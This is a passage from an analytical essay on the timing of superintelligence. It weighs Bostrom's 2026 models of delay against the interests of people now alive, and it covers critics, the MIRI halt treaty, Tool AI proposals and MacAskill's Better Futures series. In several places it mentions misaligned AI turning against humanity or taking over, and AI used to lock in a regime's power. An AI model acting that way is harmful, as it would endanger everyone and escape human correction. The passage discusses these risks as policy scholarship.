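A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. If campaigners' warnings were ignored and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to the campaigners. Hastily drafted rules could create paperwork that holds back useful products without addressing the real dangers.

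A pause might also move development underground, to less scrupulous companies or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. Countries might sign a treaty and cheat, or accuse one another of cheating until the dispute became a conflict. If chips and algorithms kept improving while AI development was paused, progress afterward could be explosive, and the world would have had no experience with intermediate systems.

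A pause could also damage politics and the economy. Bostrom mentions recession, radicalised campaigners, AI companies uniting against safety researchers, and an enforcement system that makes government more totalitarian. People would remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Those in charge will rarely be very old or very sick, so waiting a little longer may always seem prudent to them, and by the time they are old, others will have replaced them.

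He considers some pauses less dangerous than others. He most favors a leading developer using up its own lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads are now only a few months, shorter than many of the waits in his tables. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the risks above. An international ban might avoid a shift to the military if inspectors could verify it, but it would be the most likely to become permanent. He sees some promise in a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

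These are real possibilities, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. Many are also cases in which a pause fails, such as when countries evade a treaty, and a failed pause need not be worse than no attempt. He accepts that calls for a pause could do some good even if nobody acted on them, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

### People who do not exist yet

The restriction to people now alive drew the most criticism. One objection in the online discussion was that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked the species on a slim chance of immortality. If someone in 1800 had offered people with 40 years left a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the gamble would have raised their average remaining life from 40 years to 70, so by the simple model they should have taken it. Very probably none of us would then have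 been born. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can reply that this would have wronged nobody, but most people will find that hard to accept.

Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, like a party in a parliament, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. This is reasonable, but the result then depends heavily on how much weight the other parts get.

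The reader who found the error in Bostrom's table tested this by asking how much longer people would wait if they gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. When the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%. The best wait grew by at least four years in every scenario he tried. Average life expectancy hardly changes near the best date, because the gains and losses from waiting another year nearly cancel out. A small amount of concern for future generations is therefore enough to favour waiting longer.

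Existing people want things besides their own survival. Commenting on the paper, Jan Kulveit mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replied that AI might explain the world better than anyone does now, and that a wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate study of existential risk. The second reply concedes a lot, because if many people alive today care about humanity's future, then ignoring that future also fails to serve them. Another commenter doubted that they care very much, pointing to falling birth rates and weak climate policy. But people who have few children can still hate the idea that no more will be born.

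### Late rejuvenation, unequal access and footnote 21

In the model, death rates fall on the day of a successful launch. They might take longer to fall, judging by Bostrom's point about clinical trials. If rejuvenation arrived 20 years after the launch, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would fall only from 97% to about 95% for someone who valued all years equally, but from 44% to about 21% with 3% discounting. It would matter more if rejuvenation never came. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait would be almost 11 years instead of 8 months if people gained only 20 years of life.

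The model also doesn't account for unequal access to the treatment. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and everyone else died as they do now, the average gain across humanity would be about four and a half hours. If a tenth of humanity benefited, average remaining life would rise to 176 years, and the simple rule would make a 77% risk acceptable, even though nine people in ten would run that risk for no extra life. Bostrom's calculations also count every failure as death, but some readers said failure might be worse than death, for instance if a few people used an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently.

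In footnote 21, Bostrom remarks that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. This led to a sharper dispute about distribution. A reader pointed out that the simple model therefore treats a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as equally good as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% very long lives. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first launch is worse, because the survivors of the second could still have descendants, though most people would call the second monstrous.

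Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match. The second launch would also leave people with very unequal lifespans, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance. The reader answered that the comparison applies to the more elaborate models too, whatever risk remains at the launch date. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model still carries a 32% risk.

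Bostrom is right about inequality, and a gamble that everyone shares is fairer than a cull. His distinction between killing and allowing progress is less convincing, because somebody has to decide to launch the superintelligence. The surgery analogy has the same weakness. A surgeon risks the life of one patient, who has agreed to the operation, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life at once, including the lives of people who had refused.

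### From a model to a policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström accuses him of leaving himself room to retreat from a bold claim to a modest one. If critics attack the case for a rapid launch, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström also thinks that an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly when he leaves the impersonal analysis for later and disaster may come before it is published. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

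Both sides can quote the paper in their support. Its title and framework clearly limit it to existing people, but it also describes surgery, without qualification, as the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. When Kulveit predicted that people would cite the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said that he had no particular talent for staying on message. Häggström specifically fears that Amodei, who already wants to press ahead, will read it as encouragement. Anyone who read it that way would have to overlook how often its tables favour waiting. If the risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is at least four years in every version of the basic timing model that Bostrom tabulates.

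## The view that preventing catastrophe comes first

Bostrom's 2026 calculations count only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he counted everyone who might ever live, and he began with an argument for haste that looks overwhelming. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains perhaps 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, 10²³ people could be alive at once. Humanity therefore loses about 10²³ possible lives for every century it delays settling those stars, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second.

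Bostrom concluded that people who want the most good overall should put safety ahead of speed, even though, on these numbers, settling space one second sooner would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

### Why a vast future favours patience

Suppose a woman inherits land where an orchard could bear fruit for a thousand years. Waiting a year to check the saplings before planting would lose her one harvest in a thousand, but if she plants at once and they carry a disease that ruins the soil for good, she loses every harvest. The longer the orchard could last, the more sense it makes to spend a year checking.

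Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion, we would lose a billionth of it to a year's delay and all of it to extinction. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save, on average, ten million years, as much as avoiding a delay of that length. At 10²¹ lives a year, that is 10²⁸ of the future's 10³⁰ lives.

More generally, let *s* be the chance that humanity survives to enjoy a future of *T* years, and suppose that waiting *d* years raises this chance by Δ. Waiting is worthwhile if (*s* + Δ)(*T* − *d*) is greater than *sT*, which means that

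*d* < Δ*T*/(*s* + Δ).

If waiting raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, a wait of up to 12.3 million years is worthwhile. A 50-year wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only about one part in 25 million.

The formula does not include the number of people alive each year or how happy they are. A future with a thousand times as many people would make the loss from delay a thousand times as large, but it would do the same to the loss from extinction. The size of the possible benefit matters when someone weighs the future against the present. About 62 million people die each year, which is a terrible loss to accept by waiting, but it is minute beside 1% of 10³⁰ lives, so a huge possible benefit becomes a reason for caution.

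Bostrom thinks many people besides utilitarians should accept this conclusion. It still follows for someone who values friendship, art and noble character as well as pleasure, if she cares equally about each person's welfare, however many people there are and whenever they live.

In 2003 he condensed the advice to "Minimize existential risk!" In 2013 he gave a rule of thumb, "maxipok", for anyone acting out of impersonal concern. The rule, as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

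Maxipok does not distinguish between a wonderful future and an acceptable one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but make future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours creating this government, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 99% of its potential to 95%. The rule is therefore a good guide only if affecting whether people survive matters much more than affecting how good the future is if they do.

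### How Bostrom reached different advice in 2003 and 2026

In the 2026 timing models, the best wait is often months or a few years, while the 2003 argument could justify waiting millions of years. They differ almost entirely because they count different people's interests. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, another year of waiting is worthwhile in the basic 2026 model only if it lowers the risk by nearly two percentage points, because existing people are dying in the meantime. Under the 2003 argument, a reduction of less than one part in a billion is enough, which is more than 20 million times smaller.

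Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, a person-affecting utilitarian should regard extinction as the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. That would be a huge disaster, but in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come first.

He then asked what would follow if some existing people might live for an extremely long time. He thought it overconfident to put the probability below 1%, given how poorly people forecast technology. Even a 1% chance of living a billion years gives each person an expected ten million years. But existing people can receive those years only if the necessary medicine arrives before they die, so a person-affecting utilitarian should give speed some weight against safety. The 2026 paper supplies numbers for that tradeoff.

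In an online preface to the 2026 paper, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal perspective too. He says he may never write that analysis, but he left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer, so he has not withdrawn the earlier argument.

### Amodei's argument from leverage

Amodei also gives risk priority, for a reason that does not depend on people in distant galaxies. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains why he and Anthropic had talked much more about AI's dangers than its benefits. He thinks market forces will bring about many of the benefits whatever any one person does, unless the risks prevent this. But the risks "are not predetermined", so he thinks deliberate effort can change them a great deal.

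The argument concerns the difference that extra effort makes. If a charity pays for a drug that a company would otherwise have released six months later, the charity can claim credit only for the six months of earlier access, not for every life the drug ever saves. If the same money prevents a catastrophe that nobody else would have prevented, the charity can claim credit for the full benefit. The argument could therefore persuade someone who thinks the benefits and the risks are equally important.

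Amodei says that markets will deliver "many (not all)" of the benefits, and the exceptions are large. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop. A company that sells it to 100,000 rich patients at $20,000 each takes in $2 billion and makes a profit. If the drug instead treats a disease of the poor and ten million patients can pay only $20 each, the company takes in $200 million and loses most of its investment, although it has helped a hundred times as many people. A commenter on *The costs of caution*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why AI companies would look after the poor and sick when people already go without known cures because they cannot pay.

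Amodei's discussion of poverty implies that a donor may have a great deal of leverage over a malaria vaccine but very little over a baldness cure. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. He notes that mobile phones spread through Africa without charity, but he thinks bringing new medicine to the poorest countries will take "a huge effort" in philanthropy, public health and politics. He calls rapid growth in the developing world a dream scenario that will not happen by default.

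Customers also pay for some safety. Fortune (2026) observes that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe have made its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a system that serves them well for years and later turns against everyone. The leverage argument is a sound reason to work on whatever others neglect, including this kind of risk, but it does not show that reducing risks in general should come before pursuing benefits.

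### The case for an international halt

Amodei believes the arrival of powerful AI is inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on its risks, he calls it a "rite of passage". Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can stop it and that everyone will die if they don't.

Their pessimism comes from how developers make AI. Developers use an automated process to adjust hundreds of billions of numbers until a modern system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably read a goal in those numbers or write one into them. Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

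In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible before he decided that alignment would require separate work. They think people should take the time to do the job properly, and they reject the idea that humanity must build such minds now or never.

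In reply to the argument from daily deaths, Yudkowsky and Soares write that delay would lead to deaths, except that superintelligence "kills exactly the same people". This reply does not depend on valuing future generations. A 99% chance of catastrophe would exceed the 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model, so launching would be unjustified even under that model. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about how likely disaster is and how quickly research can make it less likely.

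Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 of the leading AI chips of 2025, which together cost about $500,000 that year, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

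The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years someone could use 10²² operations, the most the treaty would leave unmonitored, to build an AI that now takes 10²⁴.

Bostrom would rather pause late, when researchers have a nearly finished system to study. Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can predict when in training a system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, governments must also control everyone who could run a copy, which requires far more intrusive policing than controlling training. An early halt gives up the most productive months of safety work if Bostrom is right about how much researchers would learn from a nearly finished system. But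 if the danger is as hard to predict as Scher and colleagues believe, developers who wait may miss the last safe moment to stop.

The halt could last decades. The drafters suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have many years of success and agree that their methods work, when governments can prevent misuse, and when a single monitored project can proceed carefully. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that racing ahead could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also concede that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

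### What the years of waiting might buy

Waiting helps only if people use the time well. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that sounds right. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, compares these researchers to alchemists who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares's most hopeful plan is to make some people modestly more intelligent than Einstein and give them years or decades to work on the problem. Bostrom values human enhancement for the lives it could make possible. In this plan, enhancement would come before superintelligence and help people build it safely.

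*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, favors enhancing human researchers over asking AI to solve alignment, because humans already share basic social motives and nobody knows how to check an AI's proposed solution. It adds that even if enhanced researchers failed, they might design better treaties and institutions.

Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they want people to try several other approaches. The plan could also be slow, because if the technique worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers might need 25 years to grow up and train. At today's rate, about 1.5 billion people would die in that time. In comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that their position comes closer to staking humanity's future on a single approach than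 the wide mix of measures he prefers.

For people who are dying now, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend ordinary medical research, specialised AI and preserving the brains of the dead, much as in cryonics. They argue that any AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain, though nobody has yet revived a person preserved this way. If launching such an AI has a 1% chance of going well, preservation gives a dying patient better odds as long as its chance of working is above 1%. A patient who thinks the launch has an 80% chance of going well will see preservation as a poor substitute.

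### Medicine from narrower AI

A halt would sacrifice much less if weaker systems could deliver most of the cures. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that they can. He wants to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines great autonomy, generality and ability. He calls what remains Tool AI. A tool might be brilliant but narrow, like the Go-playing program AlphaGo, or broad but dependent on people for every important decision.

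In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* on medicine and industry, Aguirre claims that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. He says medicine does not need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because it already has biologists and chemists who would make excellent use of better tools. He admits that cures would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but thinks waiting is far safer than rushing, since "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefits later. This is true if he is counting future generations, but about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay, equal to some 15% of those alive today.

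Tools may also be too weak to speed up research as much as Amodei expects. He expects rapid progress because his virtual biologists would run experiments as well as analyse data. If a ten-year project includes one year of analysis, a perfect analytical tool shortens it to nine years, and shortening it further requires better experiments or fewer of them. Scientists with good tools might manage that too, but Amodei's century of progress in a decade relies on millions of autonomous, general and very able virtual researchers, which Aguirre would forbid.

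Other critics worry that tools strong enough to transform medicine would be dangerous. A second commenter on *The costs of caution* argues that a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 is with language would threaten civilisation. A narrow system could help someone build a weapon without having aims of its own. Aguirre wants strict limits on releasing such systems, and his answer to whether people can manage them is a clear "maybe". He also proposes legal liability and outside safeguards in his 2026 essays, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements*.

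Commercial pressure also pushes laboratories towards autonomous AI. If a laboratory's tools can suggest experiments, read the results and suggest the next ones, the scientist who approves each step soon becomes the slowest part of the process, and competitors will be tempted to drop the approval step. Aguirre's proposal is still worthwhile even if it can't match Amodei's pace. Every life that narrow AI saves reduces the number lost by waiting, as Bostrom accepts in the case of a treatment for ageing.

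### Tiny probabilities and possible people

The numbers in "Astronomical Waste" are so large that they can make almost any project seem worthwhile. If the future holds 10³⁰ lives, a project with one chance in 10²⁰ of preventing extinction saves ten billion lives on average. By that reasoning, it is better than a sure way of saving everyone now alive. Most people find this absurd, and nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero.

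The usual reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at 10 to 25%. If the risk is this large, the argument doesn't need to appeal to future lives in distant galaxies. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. The objection is still strong for an individual researcher who has almost no chance of making a difference, but it is much weaker for governments that could lower the risk by several points.

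Someone who sides with the islanders who took the sterilising drug will raise a more basic objection, that people who never exist lose nothing. One reply is that even if a possible person counts for only a millionth as much as an existing one, 10³⁰ possible lives still count as much as 10²⁴ existing ones. But this only works if we multiply numbers across moral theories, and then the theory with the biggest number always wins, much as the project with one chance in 10²⁰ did. Bostrom avoids this by comparing moral views to parties in a parliament, where a party does not get more seats by claiming that more is at stake. In such a parliament, concern for future people would justify waiting longer than the 2026 models suggest, but probably not for millions of years.

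### A future that might be short

The figure of ten million years also assumes that humanity, once past the danger from AI, would last for a billion years. Other catastrophes could end it much sooner. If the chance of extinction were 0.1% every year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point would then justify only about ten years of delay. Someone who discounts future welfare by 0.1% a year gets the same result, so even mild impatience greatly weakens the argument.

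Defenders reply that the yearly risk may not stay constant. People living around many stars could not all die in one war or pandemic. If there is a 10% chance that humanity reaches such safety and lasts a billion years, its expected future is at least 100 million years, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is again worth about a million years of delay. The argument therefore requires only a real chance of a long, safe era.

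Superintelligence might itself bring that safety by preventing wars and engineered pandemics. If so, a long delay would leave humanity exposed to those dangers, and a permanent ban could also be an existential catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching against this continuing risk. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as other dangers would lower the chance of surviving the year.

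If *h* is the yearly risk from other dangers and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait about 29 years, until the launch risk is just under 1%. If it is 0.5% a year, humanity should wait about 14 years and accept a launch risk of 4.5%. Both waits are far longer than the eight months in Bostrom's basic model for existing people, and far shorter than ten million years.

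Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also noticed a problem with improving safety techniques. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk than humanity should, so a developer who would launch at a 20% risk but not at 50% may hold back today and launch as soon as someone else's safety research has brought the risk down to 20%.

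## The view that the quality of the future deserves as much work as survival

MacAskill (2025) concludes in *Better Futures* that improving the future deserves roughly as much work as making sure there is one. Forethought, the research non-profit where he works, published the series of five essays and a supplement. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays. He and MacAskill think that people could avoid extinction, grow immensely rich and still miss most of what they could have had. People who put preventing catastrophe first often assume that the future would go well without further effort once humanity was safe, but MacAskill argues that it probably wouldn't.

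### Surviving and flourishing

In the model behind this claim, the expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. *Surviving*, or *S*, is the probability that people avoid a near-total loss of value this century, for example through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. *Flourishing*, or *F*, is how good the future would be on average if they avoid that loss, as a share of the best future they could feasibly reach.

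In the opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill puts *S* above 80% and *F* below 10%. If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, the future is worth 8% (0.8 × 0.1) as much as the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

Perfecting the future without making it safer would raise its expected value by 72 points, from 8% to 80%. That is 36 times the gain from perfect safety. Quality is the larger problem whenever *F* is lower than *S*, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the model and draw the opposite conclusion. If *S* were 1% and *F* were 10%, perfect safety would add 9.9 points and perfect quality only 0.9.

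In the supplement, MacAskill and Philip Trammell add that the worlds people save will tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened is then 95% likely to live in the badly run world. The future she saves is worth on average 1.9% of the best one, while the average *F* across the two worlds is 10%. MacAskill and Trammell admit that higher risk could instead go with a better future, since very efficient AI might make both a takeover and an excellent future more likely.

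### The common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to define these percentages. A future is worth 10% if having it for certain would be as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 50%, and a eutopia if at least 90%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a "common-sense utopia", a world that many people would call ideal. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They live on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They settle disputes by bargaining instead of war, science advances safely, and nature has recovered. Animals and digital minds suffer very little. Yet in one illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse value this world at 0.01% of the best one, using a theory that adds up welfare without limit.

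Much of the gap comes from size, because they count the people who could live around other stars, as Bostrom does in "Astronomical Waste". About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this theory even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible.

They also think the best uses of matter and energy are probably far better than nearly all others. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel because it relies on memory, and an intense experience isn't necessarily valuable.

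### Mistakes that nobody notices

Someone who doesn't care how many galaxies people settle could still worry about moral mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a rich and free society could make terrible ones without noticing, and that ours already does. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare. People who reject that example often have another. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million killings a year, and a socialist sees workers spending their lives on labour that means nothing to them. People who hold any of these views think the world has lost much of its value to something most people accept.

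Digital minds could lead to a much larger mistake, since they may come to outnumber humans. If people own them like any other software, huge numbers of them might live far worse lives than they could have had. If they can vote, they will soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

Theories of well-being could also lead people astray. Today, people who value only pleasure and people who also value friendship and knowledge all want people to be healthy and out of poverty. Once engineers can design minds, those who value only pleasure might want to fill planets with beings in simple, constant bliss, which the others would consider nearly worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that there is often no safe choice that is acceptable on every reasonable view.

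### Value as a product of many factors

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the good features of a future may multiply rather than add up, so one mistake could remove most of its value. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on happiness, freedom, variety, justice and the treatment of digital minds. A future that scores 0.9 on all five is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If its score for digital minds falls to 0.1, its average is still 0.74, but the product is only 0.066.

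MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider scores set by chance. If each of the five is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, the average score is 0.5 but the average product is 1/32, or about 3%. Only about one such future in 160 would be worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

They compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. The comparison works because depression spoils her enjoyment of everything else. But cruelty in one galaxy need not make life worse in another, so adding up the value of a civilisation's parts seems more natural.

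The scores may also depend on one another. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do better on justice too. If all five scores always moved together, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. MacAskill sees an awkward implication that one ruler who might get everything right could be better than many who would each get something wrong. He is wary of it because centralised power has a terrible record.

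*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two further criticisms. The first is that people could easily create a future worse than nothing, which no product of positive scores can represent. Allowing negative scores wouldn't help, because two of them multiply to a positive. The second is that MacAskill understates his own conclusion. With hundreds of factors, an average future might have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, and work on quality would then matter astronomically more than work on survival. About 66 random scores would produce that figure, whereas MacAskill's estimate for *F*, 5% to 10%, corresponds to about four. The model explains how a good future could fall far short of the best, but it can't be used to estimate how far, because nobody knows how to count the factors.

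### Theories of value that are hard to satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument that doesn't depend on the product model. They call a moral theory "fussy" if few futures come close to the best possible by its standard, and "easygoing" if many do. A theory that adds up welfare without limit is fussy, for the same reasons that the common-sense utopia ranks so low. The natural alternative is a theory that sets an upper limit on value, so that a happy world can come close to that limit without spreading across space.

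Most theories of this kind are fussy too. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is nearly a straight line, so twice as many good lives would again be about twice as good.

The limit might instead apply only to what humanity contributes. Suppose one happy star system takes us halfway to the limit for good things, and one wretched system takes us equally far towards a limit for bad things. If we total the good and the bad separately, a civilisation around 10²² stars would lose half its possible value because of a single wretched system. A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing, but it oddly implies that a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would be no better than extinction. Adding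 one happy star system would then make that future mostly great.

These are real difficulties for easygoing theories, although every theory in this area has some strange results. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider only theories that can rank any two futures and put numbers on the differences. For someone who thinks that a quiet rural society and a galaxy of blissful minds can't be compared, *F* is undefined.

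Their example shows how much depends on the choice of theory. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The expected values below use the values they assign to each outcome, with eutopia at 1 and extinction at 0.

| Theory | Common-sense utopia | Dystopia | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
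|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on value | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both good and bad | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

Someone who is unsure which theory is right must also decide how to weigh them. If she gives all three equal credence and averages their values, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.53, which makes it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method because it would give the unlimited theory less influence if astronomers found that the universe was bigger than they had thought. They prefer methods that give that theory more influence, but the plausible methods still rank the plans differently. A low *F* therefore depends on an unsettled question about how to compare moral theories, as well as on facts about the future.

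### A wonderful world near the bottom of the scale

A future with a hundred billion happy people seems to deserve a higher score than 0.01%. In the supplement, MacAskill and Trammell make the problem worse by treating any future worth less than 0.1% of the best as a failure to survive. On the unlimited theory, people who settled permanently for the common-sense utopia would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe.

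Moorhouse responded to this worry in April 2026, during a week the Effective Altruism Forum devoted to the essays (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he accepted that there was a "missing mood" in measuring futures this way. He thinks a tiny fraction wrongly suggests a barren or hollow world. Our own world, with all its pain and harm removed, might also achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. The fraction is low because the best possible future may be so good, and this doesn't make the people in the common-sense utopia any less happy.

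This is a good answer to anyone who finds the number contemptuous, but the scale also ranks gambles. If the common-sense utopia is worth 0.01%, then one chance in 5,000 of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than having that utopia for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that such rankings seem fanatical. They reply that a gamble can be better in expectation and still be wrong to take, for instance because it risks other people's lives. That is sensible, but it relies on moral considerations that the percentages leave out. Much of the gap in value between the common-sense utopia and the best future also disappears on a person-affecting view.

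### Whether people would converge on good values

The rarity of near-best futures matters less if people deliberately search for one. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers look for the ones that can. People might find a near-best future in the same way if most of them came to understand what was good and wanted to bring it about.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy give some reason to hope for further moral progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that we naturally approve of changes that led to our own values, and that much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with almost any goal. Past reforms also depended heavily on victims who could protest, whereas chickens can't protest and engineers could design digital minds that never complain.

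Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much most of them want for themselves. But some people will always want more, however much they have. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

Philosophical arguments leave MacAskill and Moorhouse little more confident. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien and decline to act on them. Without such truths, people who start from different values have no reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who agreed to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experience to choose, from a vast range that nobody has yet had.

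They are more hopeful about trade between people who disagree. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Trade works less well between groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. Threats could also wipe out the gains from trade. If people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and harms counted a hundred times as much as benefits, the future would be worse than nothing.

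MacAskill once estimated that the future, if we survive, would have less than 1% of the value it could have. Arguments like these raised his estimate to about 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These figures are judgments that no data could confirm. With *S* at 80%, the figure he uses, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% cuts the advantage of quality over survival from about 400 times to 36 times.

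### Whether early choices would last

Many people who care about the distant future accept that it could be much better but doubt anyone can improve it now. They say extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of other choices fade as one generation replaces another. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make those effects last. A government could train an AI to enforce its constitution, keep copies in several places, and use the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it. Rulers might stop ageing, so death might not end their rule as it ended Franco's. Parents and companies could choose the values of the people and minds they create. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely.

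A regime would not need all these tools at the start. If it could hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, it might be able to keep extending its rule indefinitely. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", adapting a term from longevity research.

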